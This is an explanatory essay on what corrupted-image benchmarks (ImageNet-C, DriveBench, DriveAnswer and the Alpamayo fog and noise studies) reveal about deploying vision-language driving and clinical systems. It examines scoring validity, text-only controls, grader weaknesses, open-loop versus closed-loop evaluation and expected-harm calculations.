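# What corrupted-image benchmarks show about deploying language-model-based driving and clinical systems

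## What a corruption benchmark measures and what a deployment claim needs

A corruption benchmark measures how far a model's performance falls when fog, noise, blur or a sensor fault degrades the images it receives. These corruptions are ordinary degradations rather than attacks, and software usually adds them to clean images at a set strength. Researchers now run such tests on vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text, with driving and medicine among the intended uses. A deployed system might plan a car's path or draft a finding for a doctor, whereas a benchmark scores answers to test questions. Whether a benchmark score supports a claim about such a system depends on what the test holds fixed and what the claim requires.

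### How the benchmarks work

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the format with a test set called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruption functions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to compare image classifiers. The functions cover several kinds of noise and blur, some weather, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard recipe for random cloud-like patterns. Each function has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. The task (naming the object) and the correct label stay the same, and the rules discourage training on the corruptions. The experiment is inexpensive and controlled. Since only the pixels change, any change in the error rate is due to the corruption.

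To score a classifier, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severities of a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet, which gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, scores 100 by definition, and the newer ResNet-50, which gets 23.9% wrong, scores 76.7. When the clean error is subtracted before dividing, older and newer networks hardly differ, which suggests that the newer networks did better in fog mostly because they were more accurate overall.

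A classifier can lose less accuracy than another on changed images and still be less accurate on them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% on changed images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust by the size of the drop, but somebody who had to use one of them on the changed images would pick the second.

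A benchmark's score also depends on how it weights corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions that occur with roughly their real-world frequency, but their published score does not use those frequencies, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression. *REOBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read satellite imagery, defines its score similarly, as clean accuracy minus expected accuracy over a set of corruptions, each with its own prevalence. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot models, explicitly chooses uniform weights. These make comparisons reproducible, but a deployment with frequent communication delays may need different weights from one with poor visibility.

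Adapting the method from classifiers to VLMs mostly means changing the task. In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question, and the experimenters score its answer. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, which asks questions about road scenes under 15 corruptions. MediMeta-C corrupts medical images. Unlike tests of ImageNet classifiers, these tests need a text-only control, because a language model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. The control repeats the questions with the image removed or blacked out. If the score barely changes, much of it never depended on the image, so a stable score on foggy images is not evidence that the model's vision is robust to fog.

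### What a deployed system produces

A VLM can answer questions about a junction, but it does not drive the car through it. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) distinguishes VLMs, which can describe and explain a scene, from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which add a component that outputs control. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of one VLA, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. A vision encoder turns images into vectors, and a language decoder reads these together with text and writes out a line of reasoning. Those two parts make up a VLM, and an action decoder after them generates the motion.

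Alpamayo 1 takes as input the four most recent images from each of four cameras, a text prompt, and the car's positions over the past 1.6 seconds. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, which convert into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. This path, or trajectory, is the deployed output in the driving case.

The system plans again from fresh images before it completes the previous path, and a controller turns each plan into steering, throttle and brake. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output in road tests, short enough for several plans a second. One bad plan may therefore have no effect if a good one replaces it before the car has moved far. But inconsistency between successive trajectories can destabilise the controller's input, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous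 Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026). A score that treats each image separately cannot detect this inconsistency.

A clinical model may draft a report for a radiologist to correct and sign, flag a scan so that it moves up the reading queue, or answer a clinician's typed question. A driving system can replace a wrong output a tenth of a second later, but a wrong clinical draft stays as it is until a reader corrects it. That reader may notice that the draft does not match the scan, or may accept it because it is fluently written. A missing triage flag is harder to notice than a wrong sentence because nothing on the screen is visibly wrong, and the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue.

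### Scoring a trajectory

Researchers have two main ways to score a planned path. In open-loop evaluation they feed the model recorded sensor data and compare its plan with what the human driver did next. The plan has no effect on what the model sees afterwards. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions, which *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production vehicles, gives in the standard form:

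ADE = (1/H) × Σ √((x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²), summed over i = 1 to H

Here H is the number of future time steps, (x̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ) is the predicted position at step i, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the recorded one. For a sense of scale, *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a planner trained in Boston whose trajectory error rose from 0.15 m to 1.13 m in Singapore, with no corruption added to the images. ADE measures only distance from the recorded path, so a plan that runs exactly one metre to the left of that path scores one metre whether that metre contains empty road or a cyclist. The recording is also only one of several acceptable drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as what one driver did under one history of interactions, which may stop being feasible or desirable once the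 car has deviated a little.

In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, normally in a simulator, and its errors change what it sees next. If it drifts slightly to the left, its cameras end up where no human driver took them, and it must plan its next move from that position.

How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends on the score used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners that had taken both kinds of test. Across seven planners, displacement error and closed-loop driving score had a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43). UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. The correlation has the expected sign, and seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link, but this result doesn't justify choosing a planner by displacement error.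 An open-loop score that checks each plan for collisions, departures from the road and progress had a much stronger correlation with driving score, 0.90 across eight planners. These results come from standard tests without added corruptions, so they don't show whether the same pattern would hold with degraded images.

Closed-loop tests have weaknesses too. Guan and colleagues list the gap between simulated and real images, variation from run to run, and the amount of computation required. Testing in a simulator is closer to deployment than testing on recordings, but it still differs from driving on a real road.

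### Five questions

Whether a benchmark result carries over to a deployed system comes down to five questions:

1. Do the corruptions resemble those met in use?
2. Is the tested output the deployed output?
3. Does the test cover the whole system, with its other sensors, monitors and people?
4. How often does the condition occur?
5. What harm follows an error?

The evidence is mixed on whether synthetic corruptions are a good substitute for natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reviews earlier experiments in which robustness to synthetic blur predicted robustness to real blur well, while other common synthetic corruptions showed no correlation with natural ones. It concludes that researchers do not really know when the substitution works. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that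 robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. However, their natural changes were things like newly collected photographs and neighbouring video frames, not pictures taken in real fog. Their result is therefore strong evidence against reading a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but weaker evidence against using artificial fog to stand in for real fog.

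The benchmarks may also be too harsh. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes another paper's claim that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it gives the model no prior knowledge of a corruption even when the model encounters the same one repeatedly. After an hour in the rain, a car's cameras have captured tens of thousands of rainy frames, which a system designed to adapt could use.

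When a benchmark scores a different output from the one used in deployment, the score can understate or overstate how well the system will perform. A model may misname the colour of a parked van in heavy rain and still steer correctly round it, or describe a pedestrian perfectly and plan a path that would hit her. Validity is whether a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, uses the terms predictive and ecological validity for conclusions about future or deployed behaviour. Supporting those conclusions takes separate work, and benchmark makers often skip even the preliminary step of justifying why their benchmark is a valid measure of its target. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 53.4% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed included such a justification.

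A deployed system also includes parts outside the model. Jiang and colleagues list lidar, radar, motion sensors and satellite positioning among the inputs of driving VLAs, and fog that ruins a camera image may leave the radar return usable. Guan and colleagues warn that unless a paper reports its controller and safety checks, a comparison of planners often becomes a comparison of those unreported parts. Even a single setting can matter. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors that look for missing people from the air, sets each detector's confidence threshold once on clean data and keeps it for all 28 test conditions. A rescue team commits to one threshold before a mission, so re-tuning it for each kind of haze would produce best-case results that the team wouldn't get in practice. In a clinic, the system also includes the person who takes the image, who could retake it, and the person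 who reads the draft.

How often a corruption occurs and how much harm an error causes depend on the deployment, not the model. A carmaker might learn how often dense fog occurs from fleet records or weather data, but the figure for Bergen would not apply to Phoenix. The harm from a driving error depends on speed and who else is on the road, while the harm from a missed diagnosis depends on how long it goes undetected.

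### From a score to a risk

The pieces fit into one formula:

expected harm = Σ over conditions c of P(c) × P(error | c) × harm(error, c)

P(c) is the share of use that takes place in condition c, P(error | c) is the chance that the system errs in that condition, and harm(error, c) is the average harm from an error in that condition. The conditions must not overlap, and clean images are one of them. A corruption benchmark can inform only P(error | c), and it supplies that value only if the corruptions, output and system tested all match those in use.

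A monitor can greatly reduce the number of errors a planner makes while in control of a car without changing the planner's benchmark score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 2% of the frames a car's cameras record are degraded, and that the planner errs on 20% of those. Out of 10,000 frames, 200 are degraded and the planner gets 40 of them wrong, which is 0.4% of all frames. Suppose the car then gets a monitor that recognises poor images and hands control to a human driver on 95% of the degraded frames, regardless of whether the planner has erred. The planner keeps control on 10 degraded frames and gets 2 of them wrong, which is 0.02% of all frames, or one-twentieth of the earlier figure. The benchmark score stays the same because the planner still errs on 20% of degraded images.

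That result depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor catches degraded frames without regard to whether the planner would get them wrong. If the monitor missed exactly the frames that confuse the planner, the planner could be wrong on all 10 remaining frames, and the figure would be 0.1%. Only a test of the planner and monitor together can distinguish these cases. The total should also include errors on clean frames. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, the 9,800 clean frames would contain 98 errors, more than twice as many as the degraded frames produce with no monitor at all.

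Converting a per-frame failure rate into a number of incidents requires a further assumption. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure probability, explicitly assuming that uses are independent and conditions are fixed. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.02% would then mean a wrong frame about every eight minutes. But fog comes in stretches, so a planner that fails on one foggy frame will probably fail on the next. The same average could therefore mean hours without an error and then several seconds of bad plans in a row, which is far more dangerous than isolated errors. Handovers also add risk, because someone who has to take the wheel in fog at short notice can make a mistake, and any resulting harm counts toward the total.

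## Questions about corrupted driving scenes: DriveBench

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to test VLMs on degraded road scenes. They based it on DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. They picked 200 moments from those drives, with 1,261 questions in total, and tested 12 models with clean images, under each of 15 corruptions, and with the images blacked out entirely.

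The questions cover four tasks. Perception questions are largely about what another road user is doing, and prediction questions are about what it will do next. Planning questions ask for a safe action, and behaviour questions ask how the car itself is about to steer and how fast it will go. The corruptions include bad weather and lighting, dirt or water on the lens, dead cameras, blur and transmission errors. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, marks each answer out of 100 using a reference answer and a set of marking rules. For multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues also report accuracy.

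OpenAI's GPT-4o has the highest planning score, 75.75 with clean images. It scores 75.36 on average under corruption and 73.21 with no image. (The January 2025 preprint and the version published at the ICCV conference later that year give the same figures.) The other 11 models' average planning scores also change little under corruption, by at most 3.6 points.

Xie and colleagues gave human participants the multiple-choice questions for 15 of the 200 moments. The participants' accuracy on perception questions fell from 93.3% with clean images to an average of about 61% across the 15 corruptions, and to 33% in fog. With so few moments, one answer changes accuracy by almost seven points, so the ranking of the corruptions means little. But the overall drop is too large to be due to chance. The corruptions clearly removed information that people needed, yet most of the models' scores barely changed.

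### Why a score can stay flat

A model that ignores the image will score the same on clean and corrupted versions of it. In the DriveLM data, 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next movement have the answer "Going Ahead". A model that always gave this answer would score 78.6% on these questions whether the images were clean, foggy or completely black, so it would seem perfectly robust if we compared only its clean and foggy scores. According to Xie and colleagues, models fine-tuned on this data do tend to memorise the majority answer.

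DriveBench resampled the questions to reduce the skew in the answers, but some of it remains. On the perception questions, LLaVA-1.5, an open model, scores exactly 50% with clean images, with every corruption and with no image, because it always answers "Going Ahead". That 50% is a more relevant baseline than the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options. GPT-4o gets 59.0% with clean images, and the best model gets 60.0%. Scores this close to the baseline can't fall far as long as the model keeps guessing "Going Ahead". On the behaviour questions, which have four options, GPT-4o gets 25.5% with clean images. This is no better than chance, so we can learn almost nothing from its 24.0% without an image.

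The wording of the questions also gives clues. A typical question names a camera and a pixel position and asks what the object there is doing. An object near the middle of the front camera's image is probably a vehicle driving in the same direction as the camera car, and a model can infer that without seeing the image. Xie and colleagues plotted the answers that Qwen2-VL 7B, an open model from Alibaba, gave without images, and found that they varied with the camera and position in the question. The model's perception accuracy was only 2.5 points lower without the images.

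### What happened without an image

Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs often answer from general knowledge or textual clues rather than from what the cameras show. Their results without images support this for some models and contradict it for others. The table gives percentage accuracy on the perception questions. "Frames lost" is a corruption that turns some of the camera images black.

| | Clean | Snow | Frames lost | No image |
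|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 93.3 | 80.0 | 40.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 41.5 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 58.5 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
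| Oryx | 51.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 |

The published version's no-image comparison includes seven of these models, and three of them (LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B) lose more than 20 points. The preprint's fuller results add InternVL2 and Oryx, which lose more than 30. Having an image therefore affects the scores of all five models. Qwen2-VL 72B loses only 1.5 points in snow but 36.5 without an image, so ignoring the image entirely can't explain its stable score in snow.

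The planning scores follow the same pattern. InternVL2 scores 53.27 with clean images, 55.25 with corrupted ones and 34.56 with none. Three other models also lose between 13 and 18 points without an image, but their scores barely change under corruption. The corrupted images apparently still contained enough information for these models to give advice that scores well. GPT-4o's planning score is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring the images or may be using them to write different answers that the grader scores equally highly.

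Several of the no-image accuracies are below chance. A model without images should get about 33% by guessing at random. Always choosing one of the two turns would average 25%, since "Going Ahead" is right half the time, and Phi-3's 17.5% is below even that. Plausibly, these models often refused to choose, and refusals were scored as mistakes. The results for lost frames fit this explanation, because accuracy drops sharply when images go black but mostly doesn't in snow.

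Such refusals did occur in another experiment, in which Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, for instance by mentioning that the day was snowy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell on 14 of the 15 corruptions, by roughly 4 to 14 points. In the responses they examined, models expressed more uncertainty, and some replied that they could not determine what the object was doing. Models rarely expressed such doubts when the question didn't mention the corruption. Even when a model can identify a corruption, it may not adjust its answers. LLaVA-1.5 13B identified the type of blur correctly about 80% of the time when asked, yet kept answering "Going Ahead".

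Refusals probably aren't the whole explanation, because the two scoring methods give conflicting results about which answers were right. Under the marking rules, the correct option earns 50 points and the explanation earns up to 50 more. When InternVL2 lost its images, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 23.5%, but its mark from GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 46.60 to 52.46. If both figures were right, its average mark for explanations would have risen from about 18 to about 41 out of 50 without the images. LLaVA-NeXT got 34.5% of questions right, which should have earned it at least 17 points, but the grader gave it only 4.20. Some of the low accuracies may therefore come from how answers were interpreted during scoring. A count of refusals for each model would help to settle this.

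A model that reports that it can't see might be safer in a car than one that guesses confidently, provided that a monitor acts on the report. Ranking the models by accuracy would still put the guessing model higher.

### How far the answers are from driving

Xie and colleagues deliberately left out trajectories, citing earlier work on the weaknesses of open-loop evaluation, and instead studied whether a model's explanations rest on what the cameras show. That choice is reasonable for their question, but it means that no DriveBench score measures how far a car's planned path would shift in fog. The planning answers are advice, such as to slow down and check the mirrors. Unlike a path, which has to fit one particular road, such generic caution suits most scenes.

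By default, the models also receive images from only a single moment. Alpamayo 1 plans from several recent images per camera, so it could track a cyclist who is hidden by spray for one frame. Xie and colleagues report that their observations also held with several frames, but the main scores come from the single-frame setting.

The choice of questions may have made corruption look less harmful. Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, taking a correct answer as a sign that a single frame held enough information. They removed cases that depended on subtle cues, earlier frames or partly hidden objects. In one removed case, only the indicator light showed that a black car was turning. Removing such cases makes the clean test fairer, but it also leaves out questions that depend on details fog or compression would erase, such as an indicator light a few pixels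 wide.

The grader is another weak point because it isn't given the images. In one example without an image, Qwen2-VL 72B guessed that the object in question was a pedestrian or something stationary and advised slowing down or stopping, while the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. The grader gave the guess 77 points and gave 43 to the answer the same model wrote with the image. With frames lost, GPT-4o got 60 for listing objects that were visible, and LLaVA-NeXT got 58 for listing objects that weren't.

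The marks also don't reflect how dangerous the advice is. In a dark scene where the right action was to turn left, GPT-4o got 86 points for advising the driver to prepare to steer right, which could have led to a collision with a white car. In a daylight scene, it got 75 for harmless advice to slow down on an empty road. Marks like these can't provide the harm figures needed to estimate risk.

The published study also tested BEVFormer, a detector that a car would actually use to locate objects in three dimensions from camera images. Under six corruptions, including fog, snow and motion blur, its score on the standard nuScenes detection measure fell from 51.71 to 30.64, a drop of about 40%, even though these corruptions barely change most planning answers. Xie and colleagues then had InternVL2 recognise the corruption and choose a filter trained to remove it. This raised the score to 35.44,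 recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

### Newer models

The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of up to 10 billion parameters, most of them more recent, under glare, fog, motion blur and partial blocking of the lens. The results depended heavily on the questions. On DrivingVQA, which comes from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 points under any corruption. On a set of nuScenes questions about counting and locating objects, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 42.1% to 29.5% and Gemma4-E4B's from 38.0% to 29.8%. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo 1, lost between 2.6 and 6.4 points on the nuScenes questions.

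A driving theory test partly measures knowledge of the rules, which fog doesn't affect, so the flat DrivingVQA scores may have the same cause as the flat DriveBench scores. Mammen and colleagues can't confirm this because they compare clean images only with corrupted ones, not with blacked-out ones. The drops in scores on the nuScenes questions do show that newer models use the image when the question requires it.

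The study also tested whether a monitor could use the models' confidence to warn of errors. For Qwen3.5-9B on the nuScenes questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 points with clean images to 63.4 under glare. A monitor that relied on this model's confidence would therefore be less reliable under glare, when the car especially needs warnings.

A high score under corruption can also come from information supplied as text. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports 96% accuracy under severe corruption for a system based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The prompt lists the objects in the scene, taken from the nuScenes annotations, with each object's type, its distance and often whether it is moving, and tells the model to treat the list as complete. The model could answer many of the questions by reading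 the list. A real car might build a similar list from radar and lidar, but the robustness of the answers would then depend on how well those sensors and their detectors work in fog, which this test doesn't measure.

### Questions with the evidence removed

DriveAnswer directly addresses the problem of refusals. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, ask each question about the same scene twice, once with the camera views and time steps needed to justify the answer and once with some of them withheld. In the second version, the only correct response is to abstain. The images are ordinary nuScenes frames with no added fog or blur. Because abstaining counts as an answer, the scores separate a model that guesses from one that declines.

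Gemma-4-12B, the best of five open models without extra training, answered 67.3% of questions correctly when it had the evidence, but handled both the version with evidence and the version without it correctly for only 44.4%. It still answered 30.4% of the questions whose evidence was missing, and the other four models answered between 51% and 71% of them. The most extreme result was on questions about motion, where Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% correctly with the evidence but handled both versions correctly only 1.1% of the time, because it almost always still answered when it lacked the evidence to judge the movement.

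This also casts doubt on some of DriveBench's scores on clean images. Many of its perception questions ask the model to tell from a single frame whether a vehicle is going ahead or turning. By DriveAnswer's standard, a model should abstain from a motion question when it lacks enough evidence over time, so DriveBench may sometimes give credit for guesses that DriveAnswer would penalise.

Training can change this behaviour. After fine-tuning on matched pairs, Gemma-4-12B answered without evidence only 0.4% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B 1.7%. Their accuracy with the evidence also rose, so they hadn't simply learned to abstain more often. But Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same six kinds of question from the same collection of drives. A missing camera view may be easier to recognise than one that is too foggy to trust, and only a test with degraded images would show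 whether the training carries over. Both this study and the one by Mammen and colleagues used fairly small open models, so neither gives an up-to-date counterpart to GPT-4o's planning result.

Mammen and colleagues describe three other question sets that change the scenes or the weather. USB applies 20 kinds of disturbance to unstructured driving scenes and scores both decisions and reasoning. AWDB uses video of winter driving, and ObsDriveBench combines camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, snow and low light. Using real weather avoids the question of whether software fog resembles natural fog, and the extra sensors bring the test closer to testing a whole car. But real weather gives less experimental control. A drive recorded in snow has no clear-weather copy with the same traffic in the same places, so a lower score could reflect the snow or a harder scene. Blacking out the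 images would still show how much of the score comes from the wording, whether the snow is real or synthetic.

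## Alpamayo tested by its answers and by its trajectories

Alpamayo can answer typed questions about a road scene and plan a path through it, so it is a good model for testing whether degraded camera images harm both outputs equally. The main evidence comes from two separate studies, one that asked Alpamayo 1.5 questions about corrupted images and one that measured the paths planned by the earlier Alpamayo R1 (also called Alpamayo 1).

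### How Alpamayo produces a path

Jeon and colleagues traced the steps in NVIDIA's released code. The program cuts the camera images into small patches and converts the car's recent positions into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. It combines the images, positions and prompt into a single sequence. The language decoder uses this sequence to write its reason, for instance that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. The reason is usually 11 to 20 tokens long, and the program picks each token at random according to the probabilities the decoder assigns.

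As the decoder processes and generates tokens, it stores intermediate results for each one in a key-value cache. The action decoder works from this cache, which covers the images and past positions as well as the written reason. It starts with 64 random pairs of acceleration and curvature and adds a small correction to them ten times. A simple model of vehicle motion turns the final pairs into the 6.4-second path.

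The action decoder receives the images as well as the sentence, so fog could change the path without changing the sentence, or the reverse. The same images can also produce different outputs on different runs, because the word choices and starting actions are random.

Alpamayo 1.5 keeps this design. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, reports that the model has a stronger VLM and more training data than R1, and that NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to make its written reasons and actions consistent. When the model answers a question, it returns only text, so the score doesn't directly measure the action decoder.

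### Answers under corruption

Mammen and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on French theory-test questions from DrivingVQA. It answered 45.5% correctly with clean images, 45.5% in fog, 45.0% under glare, 44.4% with motion blur and 44.3% with the lens partly blocked. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about ±3 points. Comparing the same questions across conditions reduces that uncertainty somewhat, but a drop of at most 1.2 points is still weak evidence of any effect.

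The clean score may also be close to chance, which would leave it little room to fall. Each question has two to four options. If exactly one is correct, random guessing would score between 25% and 50%, depending on the mix of questions, which the study doesn't give. The other four models scored between 50.4% and 55.8% with clean images.

Alpamayo probably does use the images to answer these questions, despite its flat scores. Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, which strengthens the image regions most relevant to the answer while the model is running. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 points with clean images and by 6.7 to 7.8 points with corrupted ones. If the model had answered from the wording alone, changing how it uses the image should have made little difference.

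On the nuScenes questions, the four corruptions lowered accuracy from 50.0% to between 47.4% (in fog) and 43.6% (with the lens partly blocked). With 1,117 questions, chance could easily explain the drop in fog but probably not the other three. It is again hard to estimate how accurate guessing would be. The model can't guess from a list, because it writes its own answers and GPT-4 judges them, but some questions ask only whether something is present, and a guess of yes or no will often be right.

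A third set, STRIDE-QA, tests estimates of quantities that a planner needs. An answer counts as correct only if the distance is within 25% of the true value and the heading is within 10 degrees. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 9.5% with clean images and between 6.9% and 8.6% with corrupted ones, and none of the other models reached 20%. Alpamayo may represent distances well enough to steer by but be bad at writing them down as numbers, so its low score may not mean that it locates objects poorly.

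Alpamayo's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. On the nuScenes questions, it was 51.7% with clean images and 60.5% with a partly blocked lens, the condition with the lowest accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Multiplied by 100, as in the study, Alpamayo's scores were between 28 and 32 on both sets. A model that always reported 50% confidence would score 25. Alpamayo's confidence would therefore be of very little use to a monitor in a car, whether the images were clean or corrupted.

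### Trajectories under corruption

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, tested the planned paths in *Lost in Fog*. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then under eight corruptions: random noise at four standard deviations (σ), darkening, brightening, and light and heavy fog. The heavy fog simulated visibility of about 100 metres. All cameras received the same corruption, but the car's past positions stayed accurate, so the model could still infer the car's recent speed even when the images were very poor.

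The study measured the average displacement error (ADE) between the planned path and the recorded human drive. It also compared each corrupted run with the clean run on the same clip, checking whether the written reason had changed by even one word and how far the planned path had moved.

| Corruption | ADE (m) | Explanations changed | Paths that moved more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | – | – |
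| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightened | 2.06 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Darkened | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Alpamayo R1 is robust when judged by ADE. The heaviest noise adds only 0.30 m to its ADE, while a plan that continues straight at the car's current speed has an ADE of 6.32 m. The other two columns look much worse. The path moved by 4.1 m on average where the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 m where it changed.

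These results are compatible because ADE measures distance from the path the human drove, while the last column measures distance from the model's own clean plan. If the clean plan runs two metres to the left of the human's path and the noisy plan two metres to the right, the two plans are four metres apart but have the same ADE. The clean plan is also not a standard for correct driving, so a path that moves away from it might be worse, better or equally acceptable.

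### How far is five metres?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the deviations over 5 m as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds". Their own definition of deviation makes this doubtful. They define it as the L2 norm of the difference between the two trajectories, which for 64 waypoints would normally mean:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two paths at waypoint i. If the paths were equally far apart at every waypoint, D would be √64 = 8 times that distance. On this reading, a deviation of 5 m corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of about 0.6 m per waypoint, and the averages of 4.1 m and 21.8 m correspond to about 0.5 m and 2.7 m.

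The published averages support the inference that deviation is a norm over all 64 waypoints. Deviation averages 10.2 m over all the pairs of runs. The clean paths lie 2.0 m from the recorded drive on average and the corrupted paths 2.1 m, so the two can't be more than 4.1 m apart on average. The 10.2 m therefore can't be an average distance per waypoint, but a norm over all 64 could easily be that large.

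A difference in speed also counts as deviation. A car that follows exactly the same line but drives 0.6 km/h slower is about a metre behind after 6.4 seconds, and that alone gives a deviation of 5 m. So the 70.6% figure under heavy noise includes many changes that a passenger wouldn't notice. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a follow-up by the same authors, describes a group of cases with an average deviation of 5.3 m as a "minor wobble".

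The follow-up sorts the cases with changed explanations into six bands by how far the trajectory deviated. About 5% fall into the top two bands, where the deviation averages 76 m and 124 m. By the same arithmetic, if the gap grew steadily, the paths would end about 16 m and 27 m apart. That could be the difference between stopping before a junction and stopping in the middle of it. The top two bands made up 11.8% of the changed explanations at stop signs and signals, but 2.9% in simple lane keeping. Without data on collisions, we can't tell how many of these cases would have caused harm.

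The follow-up also sets a noise limit for each scene type, but these limits depend heavily on the scoring rule. A scene type passes at a given noise level if ADE rises by less than 15%. Stop-signal scenes pass even at σ = 70, whereas vehicle-following scenes pass only up to σ = 50. Yet *Lost in Fog* reports similar increases for both, up to 0.36 m for stop signals and 0.34 m for vehicle following. Stop-signal scenes pass at higher noise because their ADE without added noise is larger (2.47 m against 1.75 m), so the 15% threshold allows a larger increase. The difference in limits is also fragile, as only 56.2% of random resamples of the clips gave stop signals the higher limit.

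### Corruption or chance?

Noise at σ = 10, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe as typical of an ordinary camera sensor, has no measurable effect on ADE but changes 18.1% of the explanations. It seems unlikely that so little noise hides something important in nearly a fifth of the clips, and random sampling may explain some of the changes.

They ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, so it sometimes outputs a word other than the most probable one. They reset the random seed to the same value before every run, and conclude that run-to-run variation doesn't contribute to the rate of changed explanations. This procedure should give identical outputs for identical images, but faint noise slightly shifts the probability of each word, and the same random number can then select a different one. Suppose the model outputs "keep" whenever the random number is below that word's probability, and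 the number is 0.62. If noise lowers the probability from 0.63 to 0.61, the word changes even though the model's interpretation of the scene has barely changed.

The path could then change for the same reason. If the program draws its words and its starting actions from one stream of random numbers, a longer or shorter explanation leaves the stream at a different point, and the action decoder starts from different values. Changed explanations would then go with changed paths even if the noise had hidden nothing. Whether this happens depends on the code, but it would be easy to check by comparing the changed explanations that kept the same number of tokens with those that didn't.

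Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't report how many explanations and paths change when the model runs twice on the same clean images with different seeds. Without this control, we don't know how much of the 18.1%, or of the 21.8 m, is due to corruption.

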